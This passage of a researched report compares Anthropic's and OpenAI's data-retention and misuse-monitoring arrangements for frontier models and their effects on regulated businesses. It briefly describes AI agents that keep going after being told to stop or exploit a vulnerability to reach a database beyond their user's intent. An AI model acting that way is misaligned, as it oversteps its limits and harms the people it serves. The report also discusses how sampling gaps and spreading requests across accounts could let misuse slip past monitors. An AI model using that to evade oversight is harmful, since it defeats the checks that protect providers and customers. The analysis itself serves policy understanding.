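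Part of this problem remains under ZDR, because Anthropic's computers still process the text and its filters can still flag it. But storing everything adds two risks for lawyers. An Anthropic employee might read a document after a false alarm, and a court or government agency might demand a copy that otherwise wouldn't exist.

Forrester raised government access differently, noting that the 30 days matched the period in a White House executive order about AI companies voluntarily sharing new models with the government before release. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order, as Forrester describes it, is about sharing models, while Anthropic's rule is about customers' prompts. Thirty days was also already the usual limit for Anthropic's API data.

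German law is stricter in some ways. Section 203 of the criminal code makes it an offense for lawyers, doctors and certain other professionals to reveal their clients' secrets. They may use outside suppliers, but they must make sure those suppliers commit to secrecy. Gosign's *Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from a German technology vendor, rules out Mythos 5 for client data on every platform it examined, citing the compulsory storage and the sharing with Anthropic. This is a vendor's assessment, not a legal ruling, and Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners. But Fable 5 had the same storage and sharing requirements, so German law firms would have had to ask the same questions about it.

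#### Banks and drug companies

A bank that advises on a merger knows about it before the market does. Anyone who trades on that knowledge may be committing a crime, and US securities law requires brokerages to have written procedures to prevent its misuse. Banks therefore restrict such information to the people who need it, and often keep lists of those people. An outside reviewer who opens a flagged conversation about the merger wouldn't be on the list. Anthropic's tamper-proof log would record the access, but the bank might want to block it, or at least learn of it immediately.

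Drug companies have to investigate reports of suspected side effects and send serious ones to regulators. These reports can contain a patient's medical history and the name of the doctor who reported the problem. Fable might be useful for sorting and summarizing them, but it has extra filters for dangerous biology, and a report about a toxic reaction could share some language with a request for help with a poison. If this causes false alarms, drug-safety reports would be more likely than most business documents to be read by a reviewer or stored for longer than 30 days. Anthropic hasn't given figures that would show whether this happens.

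#### Health records

Ordinary health records were easier to accommodate than Lutkus's warning to the medical profession might suggest. HIPAA lets suppliers store records if they sign a contract called a business associate agreement with the hospital. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* allows hospitals to use Fable with patient data on its HIPAA-ready API and in chat on HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans, with 30-day storage in both cases.

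The agreement covers a hospital's use of Claude Code only if the hospital has ZDR or Anthropic's special HIPAA configuration for Claude Code, and ZDR normally blocks Fable. Programmers at a hospital without that configuration could use Fable in Claude Code without ZDR, but they would have to keep patient data out of it. That hospital could therefore be allowed to send a patient's record to Fable through another Anthropic product but not through Claude Code.

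### Data minimization and the work of adding a vendor

European companies also have to consider the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its data minimization principle allows a company to process only the personal data necessary for its purpose, and a related principle limits how long the company may keep that data. The company that decides why and how to use the data has to be able to show that it follows both principles. An insurer that sends claims to Fable would therefore have to justify the storage, even though Anthropic required it.

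The insurer could make a reasonable case for the storage, because detecting attacks is a legitimate purpose and finding some of them requires a history of earlier requests. The GDPR doesn't forbid storing data for 30 days, but the storage must be necessary for that purpose. The insurer would have little evidence of this to show a regulator, since Anthropic hasn't publicly explained why it needs 30 days rather than 7, or the full text rather than selected parts.

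Other objections were about the work involved. Anthropic reported that companies found it difficult to add another "trusted data vendor". A company that adds one has to tell its customers who stores their data, update the contracts, and apply its internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive information to the new vendor.

A careful company would arguably have listed Anthropic as a vendor already, since Anthropic processed the same text under ZDR. But the company might also have told its customers that its AI supplier stored nothing, which would no longer be true once it started using Fable. A business with hundreds of customers might have to send hundreds of notices and then deal with the customers who objected. Anthropic's promises about careful reviewers couldn't reduce this work, because the storage itself made the notices necessary.

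A company that refused to use Fable could still be affected because, as Forrester pointed out, any of its software suppliers could adopt the model overnight. For example, a law firm that kept ZDR on its own account might still use a document-search service that had turned storage on. Forrester advised companies to review more strictly any suppliers that used Fable and to write explicit terms about AI and data into their contracts.

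### Those who accepted the rule

The first version of Anthropic's help article, preserved in a copy attached to a post by lebovic, included endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Fermin Serna of Databricks wrote that the company "strongly" supported the new safeguards, and Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's transparency about data handling. The endorsements were gone by the next day, and Anthropic gave no reason. Neither executive said their company would send its own confidential data to Fable under the rule, so the endorsements are better evidence that they supported the rule's aim than that they would accept its terms.

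*Fable 5, why retention is the new normal*, from the newsletter Trusted Intelligence, accepted Anthropic's reasoning and predicted that every company with similarly powerful models would reach the same conclusion. If so, customers would do better to control what they send than to look for a provider that promises to store nothing. The prediction has partly come true on Google Cloud, which now applies the same 30-day logging to several OpenAI model families, including GPT Astra, as to Fable and Mythos, though both companies can approve exceptions.

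Anthropic says the businesses it consulted generally understood why storing data helped with security, including many that couldn't easily accept the storage. This is plausible, because large companies already monitor their own employees for theft and misuse. A bank's security chief might well agree that someone should check the bank's Claude traffic for stolen keys, but still insist that the bank's own staff do it.

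### Did the rule reduce the use of Fable?

The rule probably reduced business use of the models, but nobody has published figures showing by how much. Anthropic's statement that many regulated businesses found the models difficult to use is fairly good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate problems with its product. Willing also describes pushback from businesses that wanted to use the models with sensitive information. Microsoft's restriction is the most specific example, although reports of it rely on unnamed sources and the early ones don't say how long it lasted.

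Some of the customers that Anthropic quoted in September also suggested that they had held back from using the covered models. One said that the new safeguards would let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. Stripe said they would "enable" it to use the models while keeping its records in its own AWS environment. Yet Anthropic had reported at the June launch that Fable 5 had cut months of engineering at Stripe to days. Stripe had evidently used the model, so the rule may have limited what Stripe used it for rather than preventing its use altogether. The September statements come from an announcement promoting the replacement, so Anthropic had an interest in choosing customers who welcomed it.

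Even if Anthropic released usage numbers for June, they would be a poor guide to the rule's effect. GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot on 12 June, three days after the launch, for reasons unrelated to data retention. Lutkus explains that the US government had issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The 30-day rule was still in force when Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so July and August would be the best months for measuring the rule's effect, ideally by comparing how quickly customers with and without ZDR adopted the model.

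## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, while Fable customers were still under the 30-day rule, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), in which software looks for misuse across related interactions without OpenAI's staff seeing the text. OpenAI mentioned recent models whose makers required customers to let them keep sensitive content, but it didn't name Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal took the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

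OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that detecting some misuse requires looking at interactions over time, because its existing filters for ZDR customers also judge each interaction separately. It wants PSP to catch people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It also wants PSP to catch AI agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop, which can happen without a malicious user. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, came with another check for misbehaving agents. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says this monitoring can stop a conversation for review, but doesn't connect it to PSP.

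### The rollout and the white paper

OpenAI promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, but OpenAI's changelog has no entry for PSP from August to early November. By late November, PSP was among the options in *Your data*, OpenAI's guide to the API's data controls. The guide refers readers to Appendix A of the white paper, so the paper was out by then, but it may not have been published in September.

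Convective also summarized OpenAI's implementation guide, which is more detailed than the August announcement. The announcement, the data guide and Convective's summary still leave out important parts of the mechanism. The white paper may cover some of them.

### Following one series of requests

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what PSP should catch, which appears in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for an attack. If this person works through the account of a customer that has ZDR with PSP, the questions go through six steps:

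| Step | Where OpenAI documents it | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Filters check each interaction by itself | Announcement | How strict the filters are |
| 2. The system selects some interactions and encrypts them | Implementation guide | The selection threshold and sampling rate |
| 3. It writes them to the customer's storage, and OpenAI keeps an index | Implementation guide | What the index contains |
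| 4. Software examines related interactions together | Announcement | How it links them and where it runs |
| 5. OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity | Announcement | The list of categories |
| 6. OpenAI decides whether to act | Announcement | The possible penalties and what triggers them |

Convective's summary gives the details of the second and third steps. The system records an interaction if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It then encrypts the prompt and response and puts them in the customer's own Amazon S3 or Azure storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. A business with ZDR could therefore have up to 30 days of encrypted AI conversations in its own cloud account. Convective points out that most compliance teams don't expect this from "zero retention".

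#### Which questions leave a record

The second step's selection limits what PSP can find later. If the question about the software weakness looks harmless, the classifier may not refer it, and the system will then record it only if the sampling policy selects it.

For example, suppose OpenAI randomly samples 5% of harmless-looking requests. This figure is hypothetical because OpenAI's announcement and data guide give no rate. Connecting requests requires at least two records. An attacker who sends three such requests would leave two or more records less than 1% of the time, while one who sends sixty would do so about 81% of the time. On these assumptions, PSP would usually miss a short attack made of such requests but have a good chance of recording parts of a long one. The chances would be better if the classifier referred even mildly suspicious requests, or if the policy sampled whole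 conversations.

#### How the software connects them

In the fourth step, the software uses the customer's content rather than only scores from earlier checks, so it has to retrieve the records from storage and decrypt them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a commentary written before the rollout, distinguishes between promising that employees can't see the data and promising that the company's systems can't.

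Customers can add their own encryption keys. According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record when these are switched on. This implies that OpenAI's key may be enough when customer keys are off, provided OpenAI can also reach the record in the customer's storage.

Tetali's talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* covers two existing technologies that could let software read data that the company's staff can't. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a computer that the computer's operator can't access, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, so PSP may well use these methods, but the talk's abstract doesn't mention PSP.

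The software also has to identify which interactions belong together. This is fairly easy when one person uses one account, but a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may send requests from thousands of users through the same key. OpenAI already lets such companies attach an identifier for each user, and since June it has had a dashboard that shows blocked requests by identifier. PSP could use the same identifiers to connect Houze's two questions, though OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it does.

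Attackers who spread their requests across several customers' accounts are harder to find. Each customer's records are in a separate storage account, so the software would have to read from several accounts or compare information that OpenAI holds centrally. The index might provide that information, though it wouldn't help much if it contains only the location of each record. Topics or risk scores would help more, but OpenAI would then be keeping more information about its customers' requests.

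#### What OpenAI does with an alert

If the software flags the two questions as possible preparation for an attack, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff use the category and severity to decide whether enforcement is necessary, but they still can't open the conversations. The announcement doesn't say whether enforcement means a warning, a block on certain requests or the loss of the account.

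The customer can investigate using its own systems. If it wants to appeal or explain legitimate work, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant material. This should work well when a thief has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief too. It should also work for a security firm whose normal work sets off an alert, as long as the firm kept its own copy of the conversations or can decrypt the stored copy. It's unclear from Convective's summary whether customers can read the encrypted records themselves.

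It works less well when the customer is the attacker, who has no reason to share anything that would confirm the alert. OpenAI would then have to act on only the alert's category and severity, or wait for more alerts. OpenAI faces the same choice with its existing ZDR filters, which it says send a similar signal. But a customer may find an alert about a pattern over several weeks harder to answer than one about a single request.

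### When OpenAI stores the records itself

The August preview included a second option, still in development, for customers who don't want to run their own storage. OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

The November data guide describes storage on OpenAI's infrastructure differently. It calls the arrangement "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly "Eyes Off". The content goes into encrypted logs, which people don't review "unless required by applicable law". The guide's description doesn't mention customer-controlled keys, and the legal exception suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs if it has to. OpenAI may already offer such keys or be planning to, but customers shouldn't assume that Private Retention includes them.

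The guide also presents Private Retention as something OpenAI can require. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, as long as it notifies them in writing beforehand. A stricter arrangement, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI's staff read content that its classifiers flag:

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | The customer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
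| When OpenAI's staff may read them | Only if the customer shares them | If the law requires it | When classifiers detect a possible violation |
| When it applies | The customer has approval and sets up storage | OpenAI withdraws ZDR for a model and gives notice | The same, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity" |

OpenAI's promise to keep offering ZDR is therefore weaker than the August announcement suggested. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from an approved customer for a particular model, and for Private Retention the guide gives no criteria for withdrawing it. This power is still narrower than Anthropic's June rule, which by default covered every customer of the new models. OpenAI has to choose specific customers and warn them, and under Private Retention its staff can't read a conversation just because a filter flagged it.

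All of these arrangements have one exception. If OpenAI's scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even for customers with ZDR. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

### Which customers can use it

PSP is for businesses and developers that use OpenAI's API and have OpenAI's approval for ZDR. It doesn't cover people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. An approved business can apply ZDR to its whole organization or to individual projects. To add PSP, it must also set up storage and meet further technical requirements. The guide still lists ordinary ZDR as a separate option, and its description of PSP doesn't say which models, if any, require it. For customers with ordinary ZDR, OpenAI's detection would still check one interaction at a time.

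Some OpenAI services also remain incompatible with ZDR under PSP. A business can use ZDR for the main services that generate text, but not for uploaded files, batch jobs or fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's examples). The Agents API, through which OpenAI runs long tasks for a customer, isn't eligible, even though OpenAI gave longer tasks as a reason for building PSP. By default, OpenAI stores the API's monitoring logs for 30 days and the agent's saved work until someone deletes it. A business that wants ZDR for its agents would have to run them in its own software and call an eligible service for each step.

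The early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable over Anthropic's rule, while Databricks' security chief had endorsed Anthropic's safeguards.

### What commentators asked

Most of the independent commentary came in August and early September, before OpenAI published the technical details. The Next Web wrote that, until the white paper appeared, outsiders couldn't check the central claim that PSP traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* complained that neither company had disclosed its criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit. Willing advised buyers to ask whether the provider keeps metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, and which countries' authorities can access the storage.

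Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, was confident that PSP could work. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, he argued that security companies have long detected attacks from indirect signals, so the difficulty is verification. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly disagree about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case evidence and the provider to keep the alert.

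Gogia warned that this moves the work of investigation to the customer. A large bank probably already has a team that can do it, but a small software company might receive an alert about one of its users and have no one who knows how to judge it. Gogia added that PSP isn't a forensic record for businesses, so a company that wants a full history of what its employees or agents did would still have to keep its own logs.

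In The New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it never had their data. Under PSP, some of that data would stay in the customer's storage for 30 days, and OpenAI would keep an index showing where it is. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had addressed whether a court could obtain such records in a case against the AI provider. Customers under Private Retention have more reason to worry because OpenAI holds their records itself.

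## The September 2026 announcement and the temporary exemption

News that Anthropic would change the 30-day rule leaked on 20 August, a day after OpenAI previewed PSP. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reported that businesses would be able to keep the required records in their own cloud, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Deborah Sophia of Reuters reported much the same, citing one unnamed person who said Anthropic had spent months developing the system with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce.

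Anthropic made no official announcement that day, but two of its employees discussed the plan on X, the technology news site The Stack reported. Sholto Douglas, a member of the technical staff, wrote that the data would be stored in infrastructure that customers "own and control", and that Anthropic would provide automated monitoring. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the system would arrive in the autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had previewed it in a CNBC interview in the last week of August, according to PYMNTS.

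Anthropic made the official announcement on 1 September, the day Fable 5.1 came out. It confirmed the leak and said that eligible customers could use Fable under ZDR until EFS was ready. Neither Reuters nor PYMNTS had mentioned this offer in August.

### Whom Anthropic consulted

Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers in industries including finance, health care, law, manufacturing and retail, as well as with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest American companies by revenue) and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Participants included Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers.

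The banks also worked through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight ARC members spent months on the project, according to Help Net Security. Scott DePasquale, ARC's president, said they had defined what a major bank would need before it could run the most capable models. Their requirements covered who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data.

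Anthropic consulted widely, but mostly with organizations that buy or sell Claude. Large banks already have security teams that can investigate an alert, so a design that sends alerts to the customer suits them. Some smaller companies that build products on Claude, such as Rogo and Factory, also endorsed EFS in the announcement. Anthropic didn't mention consulting any privacy groups or independent security researchers. The patients and bank clients whose information appears in prompts were therefore represented mainly by the companies that hold their data.

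### The terms of the temporary exemption

The September announcement described the exemption in one sentence. By 24 November, Anthropic had set out fuller terms in *Covered Models*, and they were narrower than that sentence suggested.

The exemption covers Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added after the original offer. It does not cover any Mythos model. A drug company with approved access to Mythos 5.2 therefore can't use the exemption to avoid storage for that model, even if it qualifies on Fable.

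Only "eligible" customers can use the temporary exemption, and Anthropic hasn't published a test for eligibility. In the Fable 5.1 launch post, Anthropic offered it to customers who were eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it describes as for organizations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. That would presumably include a bank or a hospital, but a software company that wants to protect its source code can't tell whether it qualifies. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organizations, and others can ask. Anthropic warns on the EFS request form that completing it doesn't guarantee access.

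An eligible customer may use the exemption only for its "own internal business applications", a limit that neither the September announcement nor the launch post mentioned. Under the exemption, a bank could presumably use Fable to help its staff summarize contracts, but not to run a chatbot for its clients. It is less clear whether a software company's programmers could use Fable to write code for a product that the company sells, since they would use the tool internally but the code would go to customers. *Covered Models* doesn't define "internal business applications", so such a company would be wise to get an answer in writing.

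Companies that sell products built on Claude can sometimes pass the exemption on to their business customers. The seller must have agreed terms with Anthropic, and each customer must be eligible. A business with an exemption for its own Claude account would therefore still have to ask the seller whether data sent through the product is exempt. Anthropic says it is working to include more products.

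The exemption may also help hospitals that need ZDR to use Claude Code with patient data. ZDR normally blocks Fable, but Anthropic makes an exception for organizations it has expressly authorized, and the exemption looks like that kind of authorization. If so, these hospitals could use Fable with patient data in Claude Code, which they couldn't do in June.

#### How long it lasts

Anthropic calls the exemption a transition to EFS and says it is available "for a limited time", without giving an end date. It originally promised that the exemption would last until EFS was ready. EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November, and the exemption was still available the next day. A bank might not consider a beta ready, and Microsoft Foundry customers were still waiting for EFS.

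Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption at any time, "including in response to misuse". The wording doesn't require the misuse to come from the customer who loses the exemption, so Anthropic could presumably end it for everyone after a serious attack through one company's account. *Covered Models* doesn't promise any notice. A customer that relies on the exemption therefore needs a plan for losing it, such as setting up storage for EFS or moving sensitive work to an older model.

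#### What still runs, and what lapses

The exemption changes only the storage and review of data. Compared with the default, it works like this:

| | Default 30-day rule | Temporary exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Check all traffic | Check all traffic |
| Usage Policy and enforcement | Apply | Apply |
| Unflagged prompts and outputs | Stored for at least 30 days | Not stored |
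| Automated review of stored conversations | Yes | Little or nothing to review |
| Flagged text | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years | The same |

The last row reflects the usual exception to ZDR for flagged content, which Anthropic lists in its developer documentation.

For exempt customers, Anthropic loses most of the cross-request detection that it introduced the rule to make possible. If a thief uses an exempt customer's key and no single request sets off a filter, Anthropic has no stored text in which to find the pattern. EFS would give Anthropic's software a stored record to search.

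Anthropic made this offer 83 days before the public beta of EFS, so it was willing to do without retention for some customers for at least that long, and possibly much longer. Yet in a risk report published in August, it had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted by Axios. Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little extra risk, since it chooses them individually and their own employees send most of the prompts. Or it may have accepted more risk because it didn't want to lose them, but it hasn't said which reason applied.

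Anthropic also changed its real-time filters on the day it offered the exemption. It began letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them, and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity filters. Anthropic presents this as greater precision, which would mean fewer false alarms. But exempt customers' traffic now depended mainly on filters that Anthropic had just made more permissive.

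### The headlines and the documentation

The reports based on the August leak described the rule more accurately than many reports on the official announcement. Sophia's source said Anthropic would still require 30 days of retention, and The Stack said the period was likely to remain. it-daily's *Response to customer criticism* explained that only the location and control of the data would change.

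Headlines became bolder after 1 September. Willing's said that Anthropic "drops" the requirement, and The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) said that Anthropic "scraps" the rule for enterprise users. The newsletter's summary said the data was "still there" and had "just moved rooms", which is closer to the truth for customers who store their records under EFS. Willing's article was also more careful than its headline, saying that EFS would "eventually" provide the protections of ZDR.

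Anthropic made the mistake easy by not stating, in either its announcement or the Fable 5.1 launch post, that the 30-day rule would remain the default. The announcement explained why Anthropic had introduced the rule and what customers could have instead. A reporter would have had to check the technical documentation to learn that the rule was still the default.

*Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default retention period on 24 November, as did the developer documentation on 4 December. *Covered Models* also stated that every commercial customer could use the Fable models under the standard policies, and presented EFS and the exemption as options for organizations that found those policies difficult.

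A day after the public beta opened, however, *Covered Models* still said EFS would begin rolling out in the fall. But it listed Fable 5.2, so Anthropic had edited it since early November, and the December documentation gives the same default.

The documentation is less consistent about storage beyond 30 days. *Covered Models* still has the narrower exceptions from June, while the October help article has an exception for automated flags. In the worst case, an automated flag would be enough for a customer's data to be kept longer than 30 days.

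"Dropped" is therefore a fair description only for exempt customers, and only for now. It is most likely to mislead ordinary business customers who never had ZDR. A ZDR customer without authorization soon learns that the rule still exists, because Anthropic's API rejects its Fable requests. An ordinary customer's requests succeed and Anthropic stores them, so a customer who has read that Anthropic no longer keeps enterprise data gets no sign that this is wrong.

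### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic says it designed an alternative with regulated businesses because they found stored data difficult to accept. Reporters and analysts have suggested other reasons, including lost revenue, competition from OpenAI and a coming stock market listing. These explanations overlap, since a company that expects to lose customers to a rival has a good reason to listen to those customers.

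#### The months of design work

There is strong evidence that EFS began before OpenAI's announcement. Reuters' source and Bloomberg's both described months of work with customers, and DePasquale's account fits theirs. They may all have wanted to make Anthropic look good, but Anthropic could hardly have consulted more than 100 companies in the 13 days between OpenAI's preview and its own announcement.

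The work began "months" before 20 August, so probably in June or earlier. Anthropic says it met with customers after they objected to the rule, which would put the start shortly after 9 June. No source gives an exact date. Anthropic may have already planned to move the records to customers' clouds when it introduced the rule, and may have launched Fable 5 before that system was ready.

#### OpenAI's announcement

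Given these dates, OpenAI's preview is unlikely to have caused Anthropic to design EFS. Willing's article describes Anthropic's change as "following OpenAI's adoption of ZDR", but OpenAI had offered ZDR all along and had only promised to keep offering it. The Business Index gets the order wrong when it says Anthropic's change came "weeks before OpenAI beat them to the punch". According to Douglas, the two companies had reached "the same conclusion" and "the same solution".

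OpenAI may still have affected when Anthropic spoke and what it offered. Anthropic's employees discussed an unfinished system in public one day after OpenAI had previewed a similar one. The temporary exemption is more likely than EFS to have been a response to OpenAI, because it required little new technology. Anthropic only had to extend its existing ZDR arrangement to more models. The dates don't show whether Anthropic decided on the exemption in the 13 days after OpenAI's preview or planned it in July, or whether it knew about PSP before 19 August. Microsoft and Databricks had tested PSP early and were also doing business with Anthropic, so Anthropic may have heard about it before then.

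#### Lost or threatened revenue

In the August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Axios reported the prediction on the day OpenAI announced that it would not follow. The threat was serious because businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, according to CNBC.

The best-known prediction that Anthropic would give way came from Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, which stores businesses' documents and lets them use various AI models on those documents. Constellation Research's *Box CEO Levie says model prices falling, excited about open weight options* reports that he said on an earnings call that Anthropic would have to change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". Levie expected AI companies to eventually offer something that "technically resembles ZDR", which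 is a reasonable description of EFS.

But he was predicting only a short way ahead. Box (2026) dated its presentation for the call 25 August, five days after the Bloomberg and Reuters reports and the posts by Anthropic's employees. Levie's remarks are more useful as evidence of how the rule worked in practice. Box requires ZDR for the models it makes generally available, so its customers had to go through a separate exception process to use Fable. Constellation Research reported that this had slowed Fable's adoption, but Levie was quoted as saying only that there "can be less adoption", and he gave no figures.

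*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* goes further and says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but it doesn't say how many. The only example it names isn't a business but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models and is unrelated to the banks' ARC. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions.

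Anthropic clearly feared losing revenue, but no public figures show that it lost any. Later sales figures can't be used to tell either, because on 1 September Anthropic also released a better model, reduced the cost of typical work by an estimated 25% and made its filters less intrusive. If business use of Fable grew that autumn, any of these changes could have been the cause.

#### The stock market listing

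PYMNTS noted that the change came as Anthropic prepared for an expected initial public offering, and The Business Index attributed the change to pressure from the offering. The only evidence for that link is the timing. Investors would want to see banks and hospitals buying Anthropic's best model, but Anthropic would want those sales without an offering too. And if Anthropic was already planning the offering in June, those plans didn't stop it from introducing the rule.

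#### An unforced error?

In Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, Larry Dignan called the absence of ZDR "a big unforced error by Anthropic", especially since OpenAI and other rivals had kept it. It was certainly unforced, in that no competitor or regulator had demanded the retention rule, but knowingly accepting a commercial cost for the sake of safety isn't necessarily an error. Whether it was one depends on how much misuse the stored records helped Anthropic catch, which Anthropic hasn't published.

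The exemption strengthens Dignan's criticism, though. If eligible customers could safely use Fable without storage from September, it's hard to see why they couldn't have in June, while Anthropic designed EFS with them. Anthropic could answer that a short period without storage is easier to justify when a replacement is nearly finished. In June it may not have known how long the replacement would take, or whether the banks would accept it.

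## How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Customers on the temporary exemption could move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) when its public beta began on 23 November. According to Pogorelec, EFS looks for patterns of misuse across many requests, in addition to the real-time classifiers that check each one.

Anthropic's developer documentation calls the arrangement "EFS ZDR" to distinguish it from Legacy ZDR, which doesn't require anyone to store unflagged text. Under EFS ZDR, "not stored" means that Anthropic doesn't store the text, but a copy goes to the customer's own storage.

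### What happens when a thief uses a company's key

A hypothetical insurer uses Fable 5.2 to summarize claim letters and has turned on every EFS control. One of its programmers accidentally publishes an API key with some code. A thief finds the key and spends two weeks using it to prepare a break-in at another company.

The thief first asks Fable to explain an error message from a web server. The key is genuine, so the request looks like it comes from the insurer. A company can have EFS in one workspace and not in another, so the outcome depends on which workspace the key belongs to. In a workspace under Legacy ZDR, the thief could use only older models, and Anthropic would store only the text that its filters flagged.

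In a workspace with EFS, the request reaches Fable. The real-time classifiers check it and probably let it through, since explaining error messages is ordinary programming help. If the thief later asks for something openly malicious, a classifier can block the answer. Anthropic may also keep the flagged exchange itself, because its two-year exception for flagged content applies regardless of the arrangement.

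After Fable answers, the prompt and output go to the insurer's storage as Sealed Safety Data, Anthropic's name for the monitoring records. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, which implies that one of them holds the text briefly beforehand. The insurer decides which of its employees can open the storage and can log each time they do.

EFS appears to store all of the customer's traffic, as the 30-day rule does. OpenAI's PSP, which stores only selected interactions, might never record the question about the error message. EFS should still have the question when the thief's later requests make it look suspicious.

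Monitoring software then searches a rolling window of records, which adds new records and drops the oldest each day. With a 30-day window, a search on 30 November would go back to the beginning of the month. Anthropic says the software looks for serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of a stolen or leaked key. In this example, it might detect that a key normally used for claim letters during office hours is now being used at night for questions about server software. It might also link the error message to later questions about the same server.

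The software has to read the text to do this, so the insurer must let it access the storage and decrypt the records. According to Pogorelec, only automated systems have this access on the provider's side. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud company can't review the conversations, and neither company uses them to train models or classifiers. The promise about classifiers goes further than the one Anthropic made in June, which covered only new Claude models.

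When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The insurer's security team can collect it from the storage or through an API. The team can also send it to the company's SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers alerts from across the business. Leaving out the text makes this safer because the people who handle security alerts often aren't allowed to read claim files.

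An analyst at the insurer then opens the flagged conversations. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the security team reviews them and reports back to Anthropic. This case should be easy to judge, because handling insurance claims doesn't require information about another company's server. The team can cancel the key and tell Anthropic that someone stole it. At a firm that tests software security, the same alert would be harder to interpret, but the analyst could ask the colleague who sent the requests, while an Anthropic reviewer would have had only the text.

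All of this happens after Fable has answered, so even if EFS ends the theft after three days instead of two weeks, the thief keeps the answers from those three days. How long the theft lasts also depends on how quickly the customer responds. If a Safety Case arrives on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday, the thief may continue all weekend.

The same process can also expose problems that don't involve theft. Pogorelec describes an AI agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get into an internal database, going beyond what its user intended. The security team would then have to stop the company's own agent and find out what it had done. A business might want this kind of monitoring even if Anthropic didn't require it.

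### The three opt-in controls

The insurer used every control, but Anthropic lets customers turn on each of the three separately.

The first is customer-owned storage, which puts the records in the customer's cloud account, under its own access policies and audit logs. The arrangement can be called ZDR because of this control. Without it, the records would stay with Anthropic or the cloud provider. It also partly answers the objection to adding another trusted data vendor. The insurer would still have to list Anthropic as a data processor, but not as a company that routinely stores its data for 30 days. Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

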